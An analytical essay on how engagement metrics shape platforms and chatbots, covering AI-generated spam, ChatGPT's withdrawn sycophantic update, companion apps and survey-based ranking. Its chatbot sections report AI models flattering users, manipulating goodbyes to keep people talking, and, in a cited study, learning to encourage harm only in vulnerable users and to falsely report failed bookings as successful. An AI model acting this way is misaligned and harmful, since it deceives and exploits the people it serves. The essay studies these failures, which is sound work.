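Generative AI makes it cheap to try many times for a payment. If an AI-generated image costs one cent to make and one in 1,000 earns $100, then 1,000 images cost $10 and bring in $100. A photographer who spends $20 on each picture would lose almost $20,000 on 1,000 pictures with the same odds.

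In 2024 the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein described 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some images showed Jesus made of shrimps, and others showed imaginary craftsmen whom commenters congratulated on their work. One image had been seen 40 million times. Some of the pages sent visitors to websites full of adverts or tried to sell them things that did not exist. 404 Media reported the same year that people in India and elsewhere were making such images to earn bonuses from Facebook, which paid for posts that performed well.

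Meta announced in July 2025 that accounts which repeatedly reused other people's work would lose reach and payments. The rule targets copying, so it does not clearly cover a new AI-generated image. Two months later Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, so it evidently does not object to AI-generated material in itself.

In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21%, were AI-generated. The account had no viewing history, and other users may see far fewer. Kapwing also looked at 15,000 of the most popular channels around the world and found that 278 of them, under 2%, published only mass-produced AI videos. Those 278 channels had 63 billion views in total.

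YouTube already had a rule against paying for repetitive videos. In July 2025 it renamed this the "inauthentic content" rule and made clear that it covered mass-produced videos, while still allowing creators to use AI. By January 2026, 16 of the 100 largest AI channels on Kapwing's list had disappeared. The other 84 may have complied with the rule, or YouTube may not have acted against them yet.

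Music offers the clearest comparison between what people upload and what others listen to. The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, a tenth of all uploads, and about 50,000 a day by November, a third of all uploads. These tracks made up about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent. Genuine plays of these tracks could therefore have been as low as 0.15% of all listening.

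Many of the uploaders evidently did not need an audience. In a 2024 indictment, American prosecutors described a scheme in which fake accounts generated the plays, so the engagement metric did not measure human behaviour. The accused had calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, earning a total of roughly $3,300 a day at half a cent a play. He needed thousands of songs so that no single one would attract suspicion, and AI could supply them.

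Deezer labels AI-generated tracks, leaves them out of its recommendations and does not pay for plays it considers fraudulent. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. Since 2024 it has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in 12 months, which makes it harder to profit from fake plays spread thinly over a huge catalogue.

### Which responses reversed

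When platforms reduced these rewards, some creators stopped and others carried on.

| Case | How the reward shrank | What creators did next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on Facebook | Facebook showed less publishers' video from late 2017 | Some newsrooms cut video or closed | Anecdotal |
| Political posts on Facebook | Comments and shares counted for less from 2021 | Pages published almost as many political posts as before | Before-and-after |
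| Reply bait on X | X stopped paying for adverts among replies in 2024 | Complaints continued | Anecdotal |
| AI music on Deezer | Deezer withheld recommendations and some payments | Uploads rose fivefold in 2025 | Company data |

The clearest reversal was in video. Mic laid off most of its staff in November 2018, after Facebook cancelled a programme it had been paying Mic to make. The writers whom newsrooms had replaced generally did not get their jobs back after the reversal.

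Political posting responded much less, and Zaman and colleagues estimate that the 2021 change cut the number of political posts by only about 0.5%. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracks 40 American news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, but the organisations kept posting. Reactions began to recover after Meta's reversal in 2025, especially for low-quality outlets.

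Neither study measured whether posts became less hostile. The best evidence on that is *Going negative across platforms and time* (2026), which examined 89,791 posts by nine Norwegian parties between 2013 and 2024. Negative posts on Facebook at first attracted more likes than others. That advantage shrank over time, but negative campaigning increased overall. Negative campaigning also changed markedly when the right-wing populist Progress Party changed its leader, which suggests that parties have reasons to attack one another that do not depend on Facebook's ranking.

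Cost probably explains much of the difference between the cases. If a newsroom spends $2,000 on a video that brings in $2,500, a 25% cut in revenue turns its profit into a loss. An insulting post costs almost nothing, and a party can publish it on several platforms at once. AI-generated songs are also cheap to make, and uploaders usually send them to many music services together, so Deezer's rules alone give them little reason to stop. In the earlier example of AI-generated images, a platform could cut its payments by 80% and the maker would still earn $20 for every $10 spent.

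## Do AI chatbots repeat the pattern?

Political parties kept publishing attacks after Facebook reduced the reward for comments, because Facebook controlled only the ranking. A chatbot company controls the content itself, because it trains the language model that writes every reply. If it trains the model on users' reactions, the replies change without outside creators having to notice the metric and adapt. AI-generated posts on social platforms are different, because people make them to suit the platform's ranking.

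### How users' reactions reach the model

The best-documented case is OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI updates it. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets, much as X chooses the weights in its ranking score.

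Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If it makes up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI learns what users like by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that ChatGPT displayed such pairs millions of times a day. Versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

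OpenAI also considers users' behaviour when deciding whether to launch an update, running an A/B test to compare ratings, preferences and usage patterns. A model trained without any reward for return visits can therefore still be released because users returned to it more often.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model's replies markedly more sycophantic, meaning that they pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The replies flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

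OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in standard tests, and people in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users had reacted positively, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

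Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers had tested several candidate updates on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations, but managers chose it anyway.

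The two accounts are compatible. Training on users' ratings probably produced much of the flattery, and return visits then counted in favour of releasing the flattering model. The reporting does not show that OpenAI trained the model on return visits. The Decoder calls return rates the decisive measures of success in this period, but the original report calls them only "an important measuring stick".

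Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because restoring an even earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

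The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It is unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may simply chat more.

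### Training on ratings from vulnerable users

A model that flatters everyone is easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce one that misbehaves only with the people who reward it. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users, whose replies and reactions were generated by other language models. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

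When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model began giving such answers within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political opinions and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful answers to 2% in the conversations about personal problems. The trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in these vulnerable users while giving the others suitable advice.

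An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and that users approve of answers at these rates:

| | Sound advice | Harmful encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary users | 80% | 10% |
| 20 vulnerable users | 30% | 90% |

A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 784 + 6 = 790 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 98 + 18 = 116. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice gets 784 + 18 = 802. In an A/B test, this third model would look like a 1.5% improvement over the first.

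Safeguards helped only in part. Adding safety examples improved scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in conversations about personal problems, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the trained model from the original.

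All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward harmful answers. The descriptions of vulnerable users also suggested that they were gullible, though the chatbot still targeted them without that hint. The study therefore shows what training on ratings can produce if such users exist, but not how often this happens in commercial products. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is far below 2%, but it was over a million people, and Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable group shrank.

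### What OpenAI says it wants

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that "Our goal isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break. It thus rejected the chatbot equivalent of watch time but kept user retention as a measure, writing that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

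In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. The accompanying goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Neither target contradicts the August statement, but researchers at Meta had warned that a platform can raise daily use by making each visit prompt another, and HH had raised daily returns while giving worse advice.

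In December 2025 Altman sent another memo, asking for "better use of user signals" and the top spot on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a push for engagement even if it made ChatGPT more sycophantic. A kinder reading is possible, since a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake and Altman was delaying work on advertising to improve ChatGPT. Still, the company was returning to the kind of signal that had misled it in April.

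Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want more conversations. Altman had once called it a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced tests of adverts on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. It promised that adverts would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But OpenAI sells adverts by the view as well as by the click, and longer conversations can create more advert slots. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that the commercial incentives are strong.

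ChatGPT's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion by early December after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports a weekly audience of 1.2 billion people. The pre-holiday rate works out to about $1.70 per weekly user a year, while Meta earned about $17 per daily user in a single quarter. Advertising pressure is therefore still much weaker at OpenAI, though it is growing quickly.

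The field evidence from 2026 consists mainly of product changes and company figures. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March to reduce teaser endings such as "you'll never believe". Users had complained that the teasers were clickbait, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. This familiar way of prolonging attention had appeared in ChatGPT seven months after OpenAI said that it did not aim to hold attention. The release note doesn't explain where the teasers came from, but training on preferences could have produced them unintentionally if people tended to favour answers that promised more.

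OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, against the wishes of people who felt close to it. Only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people, so OpenAI lost little daily use by retiring it. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. This is useful evidence on whether adverts annoy people, but not on whether conversations have become longer than users want.

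### Anthropic's advert-free chatbot

Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of adverts and presents it as a "space to think", according to AiNews. The company competes strongly for programmers and businesses. It developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released HH without such a test.

Anthropic's promise about adverts removes the income from extra advert slots, but a company that depends on subscriptions still needs people to come back, and pleasant answers might help keep them. The promise does not show how much weight Anthropic gives users' approval in training, or which usage figures can decide a launch.

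### Companion apps and the delayed goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, so their makers have less reason to count a short conversation as a success. Replika calls its product "The AI companion who cares". It sells premium features and at one point began charging for erotic messages. Some distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

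*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for instance by accusing the user of leaving too soon or hinting at a secret.

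PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a well-being app that sold no premium features, produced no manipulative replies. Adverts alone do not explain the differences, because Replika carried none but had a much higher rate than Chai, which carried them.

The audit does not show that the companies designed these replies to keep people talking. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters, and a model that has learned from romantic fiction may produce clingy farewells even if it was never trained to increase engagement. That excuse is weaker for Replika, which offers a single companion under its own brand. Whatever the cause, a company that cared about users' wishes could test for such replies and remove them.

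The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that she had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
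| Grabbing the user's arm, in a described action | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that she existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper's headline 14-fold boost was in the number of messages. Time rose about sixfold, adding 82 seconds after a 15-minute chat. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for the hint, and anger helped to explain why they answered the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite.

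Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit an app and criticise it to others. A company that measured only minutes of use would keep these replies, even though tracking users for several months might show that the replies drove people away.

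### When a short conversation pays

The best argument that chatbots will avoid the pattern is that many customers pay to get something done. Someone who needs a letter or a working program gains nothing from ten extra messages. Businesses that pay by use pay more when answers are wasteful. Under a flat subscription, extra messages cost the provider money. If a reply cost one cent to generate, a subscriber on the $8 Go plan would leave the provider with $5 a month after 300 replies but only $2 after 600.

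However, Go also carries adverts, so OpenAI would gain from a longer conversation if an extra reply brought in more than a cent of advertising revenue. Providers also earn more from subscriptions when customers stay, and they can keep customers through emotional attachment as well as good work.

Paid work is also only part of what people use chatbots for. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer plans, while advice overtook writing. The number of work requests may still have grown, since ChatGPT gained many users. A request for advice often has no clear end, and users may judge the answer partly by how it makes them feel.

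### Private replies

With chatbots, as with feeds, people's immediate reactions can differ from their considered preferences. But chatbot users type what they want, so a company can check whether the chatbot met the request. Chatbots are also easier to leave. A student who quits Instagram may lose touch with her friends, but she can switch chatbots without persuading anyone to join her.

Companies can also correct a model faster than creators change their habits. OpenAI replaced HH within days, while Facebook took more than a year to act on its staff's proposal to give some emoji less weight. But OpenAI acted quickly because HH flattered so many people that they compared their experiences in public. Thousands of people can see and criticise a misleading post, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply, so few others would know if a model encouraged only its most vulnerable users.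 In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

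## Can a platform rank for something else and keep its users?

Feeds and chatbots can both go wrong when companies learn from people's immediate reactions. The obvious remedy is to ask people afterwards what they thought and rank by their answers. If ranking this way drove users away, a company could fairly say it had little choice but to rank by engagement. But if users stayed, the gap between engagement and the platform's stated goals would be at least partly the company's choice.

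### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Facebook, like YouTube, surveys a small random sample of viewers and predicts everyone else's answers. It asks people who have just seen a short video to rate how well it matched their interests, on a scale from one to five. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company reduces each rating to a yes or a no and trains a small model on the results. This model uses the main ranking system's existing predictions to estimate the probability that a particular person would say yes to a particular video, and Meta adds the estimate to the ranking score.

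The effect depends on the weight that the company gives the estimate. In the earlier example, the six-minute video B brought in 12 seconds of watch time each time YouTube showed it, and the 20-minute video C brought in 19.2. Suppose 80% of B's viewers and 40% of C's would say the video was worth their time, and a platform uses

ranking score = expected seconds + w × probability of "worth my time"

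B scores higher than C only when w is above 18. If w is 10, C still leads by 23.2 points to 20, and if w is 30, B leads by 36 to 31.2. A platform can therefore say truthfully that surveys influence its ranking even if they rarely change what anyone sees.

Survey answers are also scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. EASQ shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every 100 days.

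If the system treated each answer as just one more piece of data, millions of clicks and likes would drown it out. EASQ therefore gives the surveys their own part of the model, which behavioural data cannot overwrite. Training then tries to reduce

total error = error on behaviour + λ₁ × error on survey answers + λ₂ × mismatch between the main ranking and the survey answers

The last term shifts the main ranking towards videos that people said they were satisfied with. The company chooses λ₁ and λ₂, so here too it decides how much the surveys count.

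The predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' review that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Suppose viewers are satisfied with half of all videos, and a model sorts the videos into a better and a worse half. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that viewers were satisfied with 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. Such predictions are useful over millions of views but unreliable for any single view. At Meta, viewers agreed with only 48% of the videos that the company's older rules had picked out as matching their interests. The new model raised this to 63%.

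### Tests in which everything rose

Kuaishou tried EASQ on 5.1% of its main traffic for seven days, in two settings.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day user retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Meta's test covered more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The company says user retention improved too, but gives no figure.

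In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys helps retention, although several platforms had told them that some of their survey models correlated with it. The newer tests provide some of that evidence, and they make it hard to argue that a platform must lose users if it takes their survey answers into account.

But satisfaction and watch time both rose at each company, so neither had to choose between them. Suppose engineers have two candidate rankings. One raises satisfaction by 1% and watch time by 0.5%, while the other raises satisfaction by 3% and cuts watch time by 1%. A company that never accepts a fall in watch time will launch the first, and its published results will show both measures rising, as Kuaishou's did. Companies also have little reason to publish tests of rankings that viewers preferred but the company rejected.

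A week is also a short test. Facebook's trial of removing quality terms looked successful after a month, but after two years it looked like a failure.

### Choosing the question

Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question only to people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so people who dislike a video and swipe away at once are never asked. Li and colleagues checked the survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. This suggests that people answered sensibly, but the survey adds information only when answers differ from behaviour.

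The wording of survey questions matters too. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get people to answer anything but four or five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. This could undermine YouTube's valued watch time, which would be almost the same as watch time if 90% of viewing earned four or five stars. YouTube has used a harder scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". When YouTube introduced ranking by predicted satisfaction, Arab News reported that the company was looking for videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

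A company can also pick the survey question whose answers best predict what it already wants. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how Meta's researchers asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Across 63,708 responses from 18 countries, the answers predicted next-day return better than likes, watch time or answers to the "worth your time" question. In a 14-day test, ranking by predicted answers raised both engagement and retention.

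This is a sensible way to increase return visits, but it makes the survey a proxy for retention. Someone who regrets the time she spends on an app may still answer accurately that she is very likely to return. Answers to the question about returning and to "worth your time" had a correlation of 0.63, so they overlap substantially but are not interchangeable.

Creators have less influence over surveys than over likes, because the platform chooses whom to ask, but they can still benefit from a loyal audience. Fortune reported that fans tend to give glowing answers about their favourite stars, which are weak evidence of whether a stranger would enjoy the same video. Some people are also more willing to answer than others. *USM* (2024) describes correcting for this with a second model that predicts who will respond. Ranking with the corrected survey model cut reports and dislikes by 1% to 2.3%.

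Satisfaction surveys would leave some problems unsolved even if the sample were perfect and every answer honest. YouTube points out that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It has human reviewers judge accuracy and lets their judgement overrule satisfaction.

### Ranking by dislikes, common ground or values

Platforms can learn from which posts users dismiss. Facebook found that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it added predicted dislikes to the ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, according to the documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People also report and dismiss posts to hurt their opponents, which makes this signal less reliable. Some platforms limit the influence of any one user's reports, or give less weight to users who have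 reported unfairly before.

Another approach favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, tested this alongside other rankings. One ranking raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and lowered insults and moral outrage. It reduced hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations, without a statistically significant fall in how people rated their experience. Adding news, up to 15% of the feed, reduced hostility by about as much but made the experience worse. Replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value had no clear effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit, but reduced time spent on X.

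The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by an average of 1.5 points out of 100 across the five rankings. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. The trial changed feeds only on desktop computers, so it cannot show how much total use would fall if a platform changed its phone app too. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed every user's feed, because creators would adapt. But creators could also learn to imitate compassion, much as publishers learned to provoke comments after Facebook's 2018 change.

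A more ambitious proposal lets people choose the values their feed promotes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1:

ranking score = sum over values of (user's weight × strength in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a charity auction that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets a total of 5 − 1 = 4. An advert for a get-rich course that scores 0 for caring and 6 for wealth gets 0 − 3 = −3.

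In the first experiment, 141 people on X compared their usual feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight, and about 62% if they had changed more.

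So people can partly see the effect of their choices, but less well as the number of choices grows. The experiments did not measure whether people would return to such a feed more or less often. The posts came from X's engagement feed, so posts that X had ranked too low could not appear. The researchers acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same method to impose its own values.

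### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

A platform can encourage people to stop watching instead of changing what it recommends. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this in 2022, and Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips of under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users between one and five in the morning, until each user had received a clip.

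The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its overall use 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, the group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People who did not open the app at night showed no change, which suggests the reminders caused the rise.

Luo and colleagues argue that the ranking system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched, and that it learned this from the campaign. The reminders were celebrity videos, so when people responded to them, the system recorded an interest in celebrities and began recommending related entertainment. For weeks afterwards, treated users' feeds contained more games, anime and sport, and less news and music.

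Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the results imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who got a reminder because of the campaign. That is a large effect for a single clip among about 400 videos a day. The measured changes in the feed were small. For example, games rose from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations across the treated group.

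Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between videos and users' preferences. This is true if the preferences that count are what people want in the moment, even late at night. If the researchers' explanation is right, a platform could avoid the problem by showing reminders outside the feed and excluding users' reactions to them from its training data.

Firmer limits have worked better than messages. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the limits that people set for themselves cut use by 16%, while TikTok's prompt for teenagers cut it by 1.4%. Compulsory caps, such as those Meta accepted for teenagers, should reduce use of the capped apps further, but they also take away time that some users were glad to spend. People can get round them by giving a false age or using another app. Exempting videos of 22 minutes or longer from a cap would also give some creators a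 reason to stretch theirs to 22 minutes.

### Defaults and feeds without profiling

Many platforms already let users change their feeds, but on most of them only a few per cent do so. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, compared with 35% who left it on when it was the default. An off switch for autoplay deep in a menu may therefore change almost nothing, even if many people would have been content without autoplay.

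Campaigners want platforms to change their defaults. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for an end to autoplay and infinite scrolling, and for feeds based on users' expressed preferences instead of profiles of their behaviour. The article doesn't estimate how this would affect use. A platform could test this by switching autoplay off for a random half of its users for a month, then asking all users to choose a setting. If most of those who had gone without autoplay kept it off, the extra viewing it produced would be poor evidence of what they wanted.

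Feeds without profiling have been studied more, though nearly all the evidence concerns roughly chronological ones. These feeds reduced use by enough to be a serious loss for a company that sells advertising. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election experiments, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed for years, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

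Chronological feeds have drawbacks for users too. In the 2020 experiments, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual feeds had filtered such posts out. They also give more exposure to accounts that post constantly. But a platform can apply the same quality filters to everyone and ask people which topics they want, without profiling anyone. The losses from chronological feeds therefore don't show how much less people would use a better feed without profiling.

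### What an outsider would need to see

Each remedy puts costs on different people and leaves different opportunities for abuse.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | How someone could game it | What an outsider would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey-based ranking | Viewers interrupted by questions, creators whose videos hold attention but disappoint | The company picks a flattering question | The wording, who answered and the weight in the ranking score |
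| Demoting disliked posts | Creators with organised opponents | Groups report posts together | How the company discounts coordinated reports |
| Favouring common ground | Creators of partisan posts, some users and platforms | Creators imitate a friendly tone | Ratings of posts by people from both sides |
| Ranking by chosen values | The platform, which pays to label every post | Creators add words about caring or tradition | The labels, and whether people return |
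| Reminders | Users, if the reminders backfire | The company publicises the campaign and not its effect | Use over several months with and without reminders |
| Autoplay off by default | The platform, in lost viewing | The app keeps prompting people to turn it on | How many people use each setting, and for how long |
| Feeds without profiling | The platform, and users if quality falls | Accounts post more often | Use and source quality over several months |
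| Time caps | The platform, and users who wanted longer | Users open second accounts | Total time per person across accounts |

To make any of these checks, an outsider would first need to know the company's working objective. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric: the weights in the ranking score, the measures used to decide on a launch after a test of a week or two, the targets that teams must reach over six to twelve months, and the goals of the whole company. X has published its ranking weights.

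The most revealing record would be a list of tests in which satisfaction and watch time moved in opposite directions, with the company's decision in each case. If the company had accepted a 1% loss of watch time for a 3% gain in satisfaction, the list would show roughly how much watch time it was willing to give up. If it had never accepted any loss, its satisfaction surveys would affect its decisions only when watch time didn't fall.

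An auditor would also need results from long-run comparisons in which a random group of users keeps the old ranking for a year or more. The company could then report survey answers alongside minutes watched and return visits for both groups. At least one survey question should not be used in the ranking. Kuaishou trained its model on answers to one question, then used the same question to judge whether satisfaction had improved. Under Goodhart's law, answers are likely to become a less reliable measure of satisfaction once a model is trained on them.

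The questions should be about particular experiences, such as unwanted messages from strangers, because the answers change more readily with the product than broad measures such as well-being do. In the review by Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically moved those broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, so the auditor should see the answers separately for teenagers and the heaviest users.

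Outsiders can partly test other ways of ranking without the company's help. Stray and colleagues re-ranked three platforms' feeds through a browser extension and used questions from the University of Southern California Neely Center's independent survey of social media users. But they could not reach phone apps or change the ranking for every user and creator at once, which only the platforms can do.
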